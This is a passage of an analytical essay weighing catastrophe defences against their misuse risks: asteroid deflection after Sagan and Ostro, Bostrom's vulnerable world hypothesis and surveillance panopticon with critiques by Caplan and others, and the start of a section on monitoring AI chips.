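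They still favoured the survey, which would take 30 years and cost about $300 million. They advised against building anything to move asteroids until the survey found one on a collision course. The warning would probably come decades ahead, and by then deflection would be cheaper and safer. If governments built the system early, control of it might pass to a ruler like Hitler, who ordered the destruction of his own country in 1945, or to a religious fanatic. Careless technicians could also cause an impact by accident.

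### The break-even calculation

Suppose a permanent deflection system could stop every dangerous asteroid. On Sagan and Ostro's figures, it would remove a natural risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, or about 1 in 500,000 per year. But someone could also cause an equally bad impact with it, through malice or by mistake. If the chance of that were higher than 1 in 500,000 per year, the system would do more harm than good. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per year would be 50 times that threshold.

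Long warning times lower the break-even point further, because governments can wait and build the system when they need it. Suppose astronomers have found 95% of the dangerous asteroids and can predict their paths decades ahead. A system built later could deflect any of those, so a permanent system would help only with the remaining 5%, which might appear too late for anyone to build a defence. Five per cent of 1 in 500,000 is 1 in 10 million, so the annual chance of misuse would have to be below 1 in 10 million for the permanent system to reduce overall risk. The true break-even point is lower still, because even a permanent system could not deflect an asteroid that nobody detected in time.

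A system built in a hurry might also fail. If it failed one time in ten, the permanent system's advantage would be the undiscovered 5% of the natural risk plus a tenth of the rest, or 14.5% in total. The break-even point would rise to about 1 in 3.4 million per year.

Only the added risk of misuse should count against a deflection system. A hostile state with its own rockets and warheads might be able to redirect an asteroid even if no one else had built a defence. Sagan and Ostro themselves expected that within a few decades many nations would be able to track and reach asteroids. The more widely the technology spreads for other reasons, the less one country can reduce the risk of misuse by not building a defence.

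The calculation can't be used to estimate how likely misuse is. Sagan and Ostro called the yearly probability of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact, and they supported this mainly with examples of murderous rulers. Their conclusion depends much more on this guess than on the astronomy.

### What the surveys and DART have changed

Astronomers have found most of the large near-Earth asteroids. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 830 are more than a kilometre wide, less than half the number Sagan and Ostro assumed. One of these hits Earth about every 640,000 years. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that astronomers had found about 95% of those between 1 and 10 kilometres wide. He put the chance that one would hit Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 120,000, or 1 in 12 million per year. A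 permanent system could therefore remove very little of the natural risk from asteroids that could threaten civilisation, because so little remains.

The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. An asteroid 140 metres wide could devastate a region, though it would not end civilisation. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 asteroids are at least this size and that one hits Earth every 20,000 years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives an interval of about 11,000 years, but this comes from a simulation in which only three of five million objects hit Earth. One hit fewer or more would have changed the interval to about 17,000 or 8,000 years. Astronomers had found roughly 47% of these asteroids. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expected a NASA space telescope designed for the search to raise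 the share to about 76% after five years. Until that search is done, a regional disaster could come with little warning, which makes it riskier to wait before building a defence.

NASA tested a non-nuclear method on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The pair was no danger to Earth, and the test did not make a collision more likely, according to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System Before and After the DART* (2025). Stevenson reports in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence* that scientists expected the impact alone to shorten Dimorphos's orbit by seven minutes, but it shortened by 33 because debris thrown off the surface gave the asteroid a further push.

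DART also slowed the pair's motion around the Sun by just over 10 micrometres per second (Science News' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed an asteroid’s orbit around the sun*). Over ten years, that would shift the two asteroids by only about 10 kilometres, while Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres across. Thomas Statler of NASA noted that even a tiny change can grow into a significant deflection given enough time. A push this small would therefore be of little use against a large asteroid found late, or to an attacker who wanted to act quickly.

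In November 2026 the European Space Agency released its Hera spacecraft's pictures of Dimorphos, the first close-ups since the DART spacecraft hit the asteroid. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater as wide as the asteroid and hundreds of boulders orbiting Dimorphos and its companion asteroid. Dimorphos is also tumbling chaotically. One of Hera's scientists told Reuters that they need to understand the damage before anyone can rely on the same method against another asteroid (*New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, The Straits Times).

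Before the test, researchers had predicted only that the total push would be between one and five times what the spacecraft alone could deliver. A defender can usually tolerate that uncertainty, since an asteroid that gets five times the intended push will still miss Earth, but an attacker would probably miss the target. As Hera's work makes deflection more predictable, it will also become easier to aim an asteroid at a target.

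### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, argues that Sagan and Ostro exaggerated the danger because an asteroid is an impractical weapon. An attacker must wait for a suitable one, can use it only once, and may ruin their own country along with the enemy's. The asteroid also takes so long to arrive that the dispute may be over before it hits. In 2002, researchers at RAND, an American think tank that works for the military, concluded that asteroids able to do as much damage as a nuclear weapon could be found every month or two. But they thought an attack would take at least months, and that countries with nuclear arsenals might find such weapons "of only academic interest".

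Aiming an asteroid is also harder than deflecting one. A defender can push it almost anywhere, while an attacker has to hit one small planet and may want to hit a particular country. If other countries notice in time, they can deflect the asteroid, which is again the easier task. The attacker could correct its path with further explosions, as in Sagan and Ostro's herding method, but each explosion would give other countries another chance to notice.

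These arguments are convincing for governments that want to gain something from a war. Sagan and Ostro were more worried about someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately and would be attracted by the scale of the destruction. Founders Pledge replies that such a person has cheaper options, such as a contagious biological weapon. This is a good answer for a cult, which is unlikely to have a space programme, but it is less reassuring about a dictator with rockets and a few warheads. Sagan and Ostro knew of no other way to destroy global civilisation with a small number of nuclear weapons.

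Defenders could push the asteroid away again only if they already had a deflection system, so this possibility is also an awkward argument for waiting to build one. If every peaceful country waited, a state that had secretly built its own system might face no opposition for months or years.

Even a very small risk of misuse may exceed the break-even point. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a ruler able to redirect an asteroid wants to destroy civilisation, a 1 in 100 chance that he would choose this method, and a 1 in 10 chance that others would fail to stop him, the yearly risk is 1 in a million. If the alternative were no defence at all, the break-even point would be 1 in 500,000, so a permanent system would be worth having. If astronomers had found 95% of the dangerous asteroids and governments could build a defence later, the break-even point would be lower and the system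 would not be worth having. The three starting probabilities are guesses, and nobody has a good way to improve them.

Ord's view fits this result. He thinks people are extremely unlikely to cause an asteroid to hit Earth, but that this may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has become less worried. It used to say that deliberate deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century, but revised its page in December 2024 to reflect Founders Pledge's arguments.

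The risk could grow if people settle other planets. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that a colony on Mars would be closer to the main asteroid belt and would not suffer the effects of an impact on Earth. Mining might also make moving asteroids routine there. Founders Pledge accepts that this could make an attack more likely, but expects a civilisation that advanced to have better weapons than asteroids.

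### Shared data and international control

Many safeguards against surveillance are of little use here. Warrants don't apply to asteroids, and deleting records of an asteroid's orbit would make people less safe. But openness is easier than it is for an intelligence agency, because the public can see all the tracking data without anyone losing their privacy.

A secret attack is more difficult if many countries track the same asteroids. Sagan and Ostro doubted that governments would share all their data, or pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away. They also thought an attacker might hide the explosions behind the asteroid. But astronomers could detect the deflection later, without seeing the explosions, if they found that the asteroid had left its predicted path. Telescopes on Earth detected the change in Dimorphos's orbit, so outsiders can check some deflections for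 themselves. Such checks help only if somebody observes the asteroid again while there is still time to respond.

Founders Pledge lists further measures that governments could agree on, although it doubts that they are a good use of charitable money. A country planning a deflection could tell others the exact path in advance. Governments could require mining companies to keep any asteroids they move at least a set distance from Earth. Founders Pledge also thinks hackers could more easily disable a mission to stop a dangerous asteroid than steer a harmless one into Earth, since steering requires precision that the spacecraft may not have.

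Sagan and Ostro called it "wildly unrealistic" at the time to give the United Nations sole control or to spread the technology among many countries so that they could restrain one another. UNSCOM's experience supports their doubts about the UN, because UNSCOM could not control the American technicians who worked on its equipment. Deudney would leave both tracking and deflection to a consortium of the world's leading states, but Stevenson notes that he doesn't make clear which states would belong. Membership would matter even if nobody had bad intentions, because a push that was too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another, and the second country would want a say in the decision.

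### Which methods are safest?

A 2007 NASA report favoured nuclear explosions for deflecting asteroids. In response, Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* argues that such explosions are too imprecise, since they might push an asteroid onto a path that brings it back a few years later. The article favours crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid instead. If the asteroid needed a further correction, a second spacecraft, called a *gravity tractor*, could hover nearby and use its own gravity to pull the asteroid slowly.

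Ord suggests that nuclear explosions might be among the best methods to develop, because they could knock an asteroid off course but could not easily direct it at a particular country. The two views conflict because they address different dangers. A gravity tractor lowers the risk of an accident, but it also offers the fine control an attacker would need. Imprecision also offers little protection against an attacker who doesn't care which country the asteroid hits.

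Preparing nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids could also make nuclear war or other violent conflict more likely, for example by giving governments a reason not to disarm. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) examines this possibility. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, Baum says he reached no definitive conclusion, partly because experts don't know whether nuclear weapons make violent conflict more or less dangerous on balance. He thinks nuclear deflection would probably increase risk overall, but he has low confidence in this judgement.

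Spacecraft collisions avoid this problem and suit the smaller asteroids that astronomers are still looking for. They are much less useful for moving an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation, which limits the damage anyone could do with them. Sagan and Ostro had set aside non-nuclear methods as too weak or too far in the future, but since DART this is no longer true for an asteroid the size of Dimorphos.

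### Postponing the capability

Sagan and Ostro's main safeguard was to postpone building the system. Unlike a sunset clause, postponement withholds the power until there is a specific need for it, so until then nobody has to guard the system or persuade its owner to give it up.

Waiting to build a deflection system works for large asteroids because astronomers can predict their paths decades ahead, whereas a new virus may leave only weeks to prepare. Research such as DART and Hera makes it safer to wait, because engineers who build a system later will know more about what works. A test also creates much less danger than a permanent fleet of armed rockets, although potential attackers learn something from it.

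Postponement may be hard to maintain politically. Sagan and Ostro expected better surveys to reveal thousands of near misses before astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth soon. They feared that frightened voters would demand a defence against threats that did not exist, and wanted NASA to explain the real odds to the public.

Comets from the outer solar system are the main exception to their advice, because astronomers may see one only a few months before it arrives. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up to a quarter of the serious impact risk. They still opposed a permanent defence against comets, because it would probably cost more than the world could afford and create dangers they considered even less acceptable.

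## Universal surveillance against catastrophe: the vulnerable world hypothesis

Governments may get no warning of a dangerous invention, whereas astronomers will probably see a large asteroid coming decades ahead, so governments can wait to build a defence against one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive a discovery that let almost anyone kill millions of people, and one possible answer is to watch everyone all the time.

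### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has pulled one out yet, which he attributes to luck, and such a technology could not be un-invented.

His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard might have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. No government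 could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation, and before long people would have started destroying cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The *semi-anarchic default condition* is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

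- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of it.
- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

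Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, one of his critics, points out in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that statistics can't settle the matter until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
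|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
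| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, devastating flaw | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to cause destruction and how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

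Experts have made large mistakes about new weapons, which makes the hidden flaws of Type 0 more plausible. Before an American bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and possibly as much as 8. The yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fortunately, scientists were right when they calculated earlier that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire.

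Surveillance of the public matters mainly for Type 1. Governments can usually catch polluters after the fact, so they don't need to watch everyone to prevent a Type 2b disaster. Against a Type 2a threat, where states are the danger, more control over citizens could increase it. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

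### Why the other remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technological development would be impossible to enforce and would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it doesn't help if a discovery is easy to use and there is no good defence against it.

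Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, and reducing the number of people who would cause mass destruction helps surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving this second group, the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. The benefit depends on how destructive the next such technology is, and nobody knows whether it would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. If it takes thousands of attackers to devastate civilisation, halving their number might save it, but if it takes only one or two, enough attackers would remain.

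The remaining option is to stop each attacker before he acts. If the materials are in every home and the instructions are public, a state can do this only by seeing what people do at home. Some countries would object that such surveillance violates their citizens' right to privacy. Bostrom writes that if a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to set up the necessary controls, so some kind of global authority might have to compel that state to do so.

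### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". The original panopticon was an 18th-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. He chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how a state might use the system.

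Suppose Maria is brewing beer in her kitchen in Ohio. Her tag sends encrypted video and sound to a data centre, where AI software classifies her hand movements and the objects around her. The software matches her flasks to similar ones in a video of someone growing bacteria, so it sends the feed to a monitoring station. A "freedom officer" there watches and asks Maria through the tag to show him the label on the yeast. If he is still worried, he can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Maria may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings.

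The sketch includes some protections against abuse. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors monitor everything the officers do. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the software could instead send an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and that the authorities would see the full feed only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating. In another, he suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags.

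Like the audits of police camera searches, these protections would work better against a rogue officer than against the government itself, which could change what the software looks for. If the software began to flag people printing opposition leaflets, the officers could follow every rule and still help suppress the opposition. A jury of 100 citizens would be a better safeguard, as long as the government didn't choose the citizens and they weren't afraid of retaliation for their votes.

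### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world economic output. Covering the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That is 1.2% of that year's world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), or 0.8% at purchasing-power rates (roughly $135 trillion), which allow for lower prices in poorer countries.

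His claim was therefore true only at purchasing-power rates. These rates suit the wages of local officers, but market rates are better for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices. Economic growth and inflation have since brought the share down to about 1% at market rates too.

The $140 is an assumption about how far costs might fall, and Bostrom doesn't estimate what the system would cost to build. The $140 comes to 38 cents a day, which is too little to pay a person to watch each feed, so software would have to do nearly all of the watching. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would probably save money overall, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

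### A hundred innocent people for each plotter

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty. Suppose one in a million is plotting mass murder, and the software catches every plotter but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 innocent people. In a city of a million, it would flag the one plotter and about 100 innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1% chance of being the plotter. Worldwide, it would flag about 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people.

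The software is right about 99.99% of innocent people, but it still flags many more innocents than plotters because innocent people are so much more numerous. If there were one plotter per 10 million people, it would flag 1,000 innocents for each plotter. At the original rate of one plotter per million, it would have to be wrong about only one innocent person in a million to flag just one innocent for each plotter.

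The number of false alarms also depends on how often the software assesses each person. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 innocent people every day rather than once, a city of a million would have about 36,500 false alarms a year.

Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an officer could clear each false alarm in ten minutes, about 17,000 officers working eight-hour days could deal with 800,000 a day, and most people would suffer nothing worse than an awkward conversation. Imprisonment would do far more harm. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking people up whenever unreliable signs suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He predicts that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support "incarcerating a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". He is not recommending this, and he adds that keeping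 such people away from dangerous materials might be enough.

The system would also miss some plotters. If it stopped 99.9% of 8,000, eight would succeed. That would be an enormous achievement if each could destroy only one city, but a failure if each could release a pathogen that killed billions. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. Any detector can miss fewer plotters if it flags more people, so guarding against the worst threats would also produce the most false alarms.

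### Why Bostrom would not simply wait

Bostrom doubts that a state could wait for a black ball to appear and then build a surveillance system in time, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might be as short as hours or days. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions.

A compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might also reduce the risk of tyranny, if it replaced a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise rush through. The Patriot Act is evidence that frightened legislatures do rush such measures through. Still, a system on standby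 would let any government start watching people as easily as Israel's security service started tracing infections.

Bostrom presents his argument as a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, but gives no overall verdict. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that other considerations might outweigh it. He names several, including despots who become impossible to overthrow and people who grow bland because everything they say is on the record.

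Tabarrok at first wrote as if Bostrom had proposed the Panopticon as a cure for every such danger. Several readers objected that Bostrom analyses the idea without recommending it, and Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was sloppy. But he pointed to the list of policy implications at the top of the paper, where Bostrom writes that civilisation "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general ability to deal with black balls of this kind. The readers were right that this is not a recommendation, but it is still a strong claim that one can dispute without misreading Bostrom.

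Tabarrok disputes the argument because there are other defences, such as cheap vaccines, protective masks and stronger immune systems. One reader replied that a technology counts as a black ball only if it devastates civilisation by default, which already assumes that masks and vaccines won't be enough. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is then necessary only because Bostrom has defined the problem that way. Both points are fair, and together they show that the argument depends on whether there are discoveries that are cheap to use, devastating and impossible to defend against in time, which nobody knows.

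### The argument that such control would be turned against the public

The best-developed case that permanent tyranny could itself be a global catastrophe is a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Combined with Tabarrok's objections, it gives an argument with four premises:

1. A system that can stop anyone, anywhere, from causing a catastrophe has to be centralised and hard to resist.
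2. The people who control it will sooner or later change or become corrupt.
3. Technology can make their rule permanent.
4. Permanent tyranny is comparable to the catastrophe that the system would prevent.

If all four are true, building the system replaces one catastrophic risk with another. Each can be challenged.

Tabarrok argues that a state charged with preventing catastrophe has to keep itself in power, because losing control might allow a catastrophe. It would therefore come to treat all dissent as a danger. A reader replied that a well-designed institution would not confuse its own survival with the public good, and that the world might need unusually strong controls only for a limited period. Tabarrok answered that this works only if there is a reliable way to take the powers back.

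Bostrom himself suggests structured transparency, with a system that runs only if several independent parties agree. Suppose a court, the opposition and three other bodies each held a digital key, and any three keys could unlock a person's feed. No single body could then spy on anyone or block an urgent search, though a ruler who won over three of them could do both. The system also doesn't have to belong to a world government, since each country could run its own and let the others inspect it. Control therefore has to be hard for an individual to resist, but it can be divided. Bostrom's argument doesn't guarantee that it will be, because he says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough if one superpower could impose safety on everyone else.

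**Will the people in control become corrupt?** Tabarrok expects a global state to serve narrow interests, as governments do now when they subsidise farming. He notes that economists have known for centuries that these subsidies are wasteful, but governments still pay them because farmers are well organised and taxpayers are not. A global state might also seek out dangerous technologies to stay ahead of its subjects. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority might keep some nuclear weapons.

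Wasteful subsidies are very different from tyranny, and rulers have a personal interest in preventing pandemics that could kill them. But even a small annual risk of tyranny adds up. If the chance that a tyrant takes over were 0.5% a year, it would be about 39% over a century and over 99% over a thousand years. The cumulative risk matters less if people can recover from tyranny, as they have many times, so the argument depends heavily on whether the next tyranny could be permanent.

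**Could tyranny become permanent?** In a 2005 preview of his chapter, published on the economics website Econlib, Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. He thinks they were short-lived largely because of accidents of succession. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened only because later leaders did not want to carry on as before. Those leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by cutting itself off from the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

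Caplan regards world government as the most dangerous political development because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its officials would have no freer country to envy. He also lists technologies that could solve the succession problem, such as brain scans or genetic tests that keep sceptics out of the ruling party, and drugs that let a dictator live for centuries.

Caplan thinks surveillance would make dissent easier to suppress but would probably not make tyranny last longer, because past tyrannies were already very good at suppressing dissent and were ended by secret doubters at the top. This is a useful objection to the third premise, but the Panopticon would go further than the two-way television sets he had in mind. An official who wants to reform the system needs allies, and a tag that recorded every private conversation could expose him as soon as he spoke to one. It would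 not expose an official who told nobody until he was in charge.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against global tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger lies in what it might become with no outside world as a safety valve.

**Is permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe?** Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Others would say that people under a tyranny are at least alive, and that a tyranny predicted to be permanent might still end, whereas extinction can't be reversed. Caplan also points out that a future tyranny might need little violence if drugs or genetic engineering had made everyone docile, though whether that would make it any better is debatable.

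The answer also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at the death of 15% of humanity. That would be more than twice the combined toll, as a share of the population, of both world wars and the 1918 flu, but the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that lasted forever would probably be worse. It is much harder to say whether it would be worse than human extinction.

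### When the system would be worth the risk

Both sides can accept a fuller version of the break-even test for asteroid defences. The system is worth building only if

P × E × C > Q × T + K

P is the probability of catastrophe without the system, E is the share of that risk the system would remove, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be. Q is the probability of permanent tyranny that the system would add, and T is how bad the tyranny would be. K is the everyday harm of being watched, even if nothing else goes wrong.

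Caplan is one of the few people to have put numbers on part of this. In his chapter he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate changes a lot with the circumstances:

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
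| Genetic screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

Suppose surveillance required a world government and so raised the risk of permanent tyranny by 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. If the risk of catastrophe over the same period were 10% and the system halved it, that risk would fall by only 5 points. The system would do more harm than good if tyranny were more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, even without counting everyday harms. If the risk of catastrophe were 60% and the system removed nine-tenths of it, that risk would fall by 54 points, and tyranny would have to be 2.7 times as bad as the catastrophe to cancel out the benefit.

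These figures only illustrate how the test works. Caplan's numbers are admittedly guesswork, and he was not estimating the effect of surveillance. Still, they suggest that the number of independent countries matters more than the extent of surveillance. If every country ran its own surveillance system and none of them merged, the added risk might be much smaller, although Caplan also warns that a world divided among a few totalitarian states could be stable.

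Caplan agrees that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be "the lesser evil", but he doubts that people who predict such doom are usually right. He argues that few of the problems that seemed intolerable in the past turned out to be so, and that many were less bad than the cure. This is a good reason to distrust alarm in general, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a case in which doing nothing had been fatal. In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

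### Would repression create more attackers?

The test above treats the number of plotters as fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that repression could increase that number. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to repression, repression radicalises people, and the new plotters become a reason for more surveillance.

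Cruelty plausibly makes some people want revenge, but a novel can't show how many of them would want to destroy the world. The effect would also have to be large to cancel the system's benefit. If the system stopped 90% of plotters, repression would have to multiply their number by ten before as many got through as without the system. By Bostrom's reasoning about halving the apocalyptic residual, doubling it would raise the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. The effect matters most for a technology so destructive that one successful plotter is enough, since every additional plotter is another chance for the system to fail.

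Ćirković reads Bostrom as proposing measures in proportion to the threat, not as advocating tyranny, and accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the Panopticon. He would first try to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the black balls. He points out that a good mechanic can find the fault in a car without monitoring every part. But inventions are harder to predict than faults in a car, and a map that marked every black ball would be very useful to the apocalyptic residual.

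### Who gains from "existential security"?

Ćirković thinks that Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry have misunderstood Bostrom on this point. In *Existential security* (2023), they regard the hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. They ask who gets to decide what "humanity" is and what threatens it. Powerful states have often used violence in humanity's name, and measures to protect the species could come to be run by "a global security elite" that serves its own interests.

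Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is a direct danger already approaching, while a risk is only the possibility of future harm. Emergency measures against a threat can end when it has passed, but there is always some possibility of future harm. Hobson and Corry credit Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp with pointing out that Bostrom's paper blurs this difference and so justifies exceptional measures against the mere possibility of a disaster. Cremer and Kemp want the study of such risks to draw on a wider range of people and become more democratic.

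None of this shows that the world is safe. A pathogen that killed billions would also kill people who distrust the security services, and poor countries would probably suffer most. But who decides is a practical question, because somebody would have to write the list of forbidden activities and choose who, if anyone, could go without a tag. The governments with the best surveillance technology would have a large say in both. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, which would rule out a ban on protest, but his sketch doesn't explain who would enforce that limit.

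### Which legal checks could survive?

Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". Wright imagined international inspectors who would search a freezer for anthrax only if evidence cast suspicion on its owner, which is close to how an ordinary warrant works. The Panopticon would search every freezer without prior suspicion.

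A warrant for each person watched would therefore be impossible, but a judge could approve later steps. The software might monitor Maria's kitchen without anyone's permission, but an officer would need a judge's approval to see her face, learn her name or enter her home. This resembles the proposal to require a warrant before the FBI reads an American's messages in Section 702 data. In an emergency, the officer could act first and seek approval afterwards, as the British rules for urgent targeted warrants allow.

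The standard of evidence would be harder to keep. A flag that is right 1% of the time falls far short of probable cause. It might justify questioning the wearer through the tag, but an arrest should require more evidence. A law that let the state imprison people on a 1% suspicion would give up the principle behind probable cause.

An oversight body would be more important than it is now, and would have to inspect the software as well as the officers. Changing what the software looks for would be the most dangerous act, so each change could require the consent of people the government doesn't control. Publishing the full list of what it looks for might teach plotters how to avoid detection. The public could still see how many people the system flagged, questioned and arrested, and how many of them were innocent, but would have to rely on inspectors for the rest.

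Bostrom's sketch includes no judge and no rule on deletion. Destroying unflagged recordings within hours would stop a later government from searching years of private conversations for its opponents, but not from watching those opponents from then on.

A sunset clause would have the same weakness it usually has against a lasting danger, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't show whether the power is still needed. The legislators who voted on renewal would also wear tags, as would judges, journalists and opposition leaders. Exempting them would let a plotter escape surveillance by joining one of these groups, but without an exemption, a government that got around the safeguards could listen to every plan to remove it.

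This is a problem for all the checks, because they depend on people who can meet each other and disagree with the government in private. Keys held by courts and opposition parties would help as long as those institutions stayed independent. In a single country, foreign governments and exiles could also raise the alarm, but a world government would have no one outside it.

Bostrom himself suggests that it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials and equipment. These measures would protect against fewer dangers but would leave most people unmonitored, including the judges and politicians who have to keep the system in check.

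## Monitoring AI chips and developers

Bostrom's imaginary tags monitor people because, in his example, anyone can buy the glass, metal and battery. When a dangerous technology depends on something rare, a state can track that thing instead of people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested this in *Surveil things, not people* (2018), a year before Bostrom's paper came out. He also feared that one person's share of the world's resources might some day be enough to destroy it.

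Governments already monitor some materials this way. *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong, 2020) asked whether a surveillance system limited to the largest threats might be necessary. One reader replied that agencies would soon lobby to use it against ordinary terrorism too. The reader preferred records of particular materials, like the sales records US gun dealers must keep for at least 20 years, and thought companies that make synthetic DNA could do the same. But such records seemed unlikely to work for cyber weapons, since people can write those on any computer.

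Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable AI models, so AI may be easier to monitor than other software.

### Why computing hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument that computing power, or *compute*, is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. People can copy data and algorithms endlessly, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. A large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Regulators can count the operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) used to train a model, and very few companies can design or make the chips. In 2022 only about one in 400,000 chips produced was an AI chip for data centres, so rules for these chips could exempt Maria's phone and laptop.

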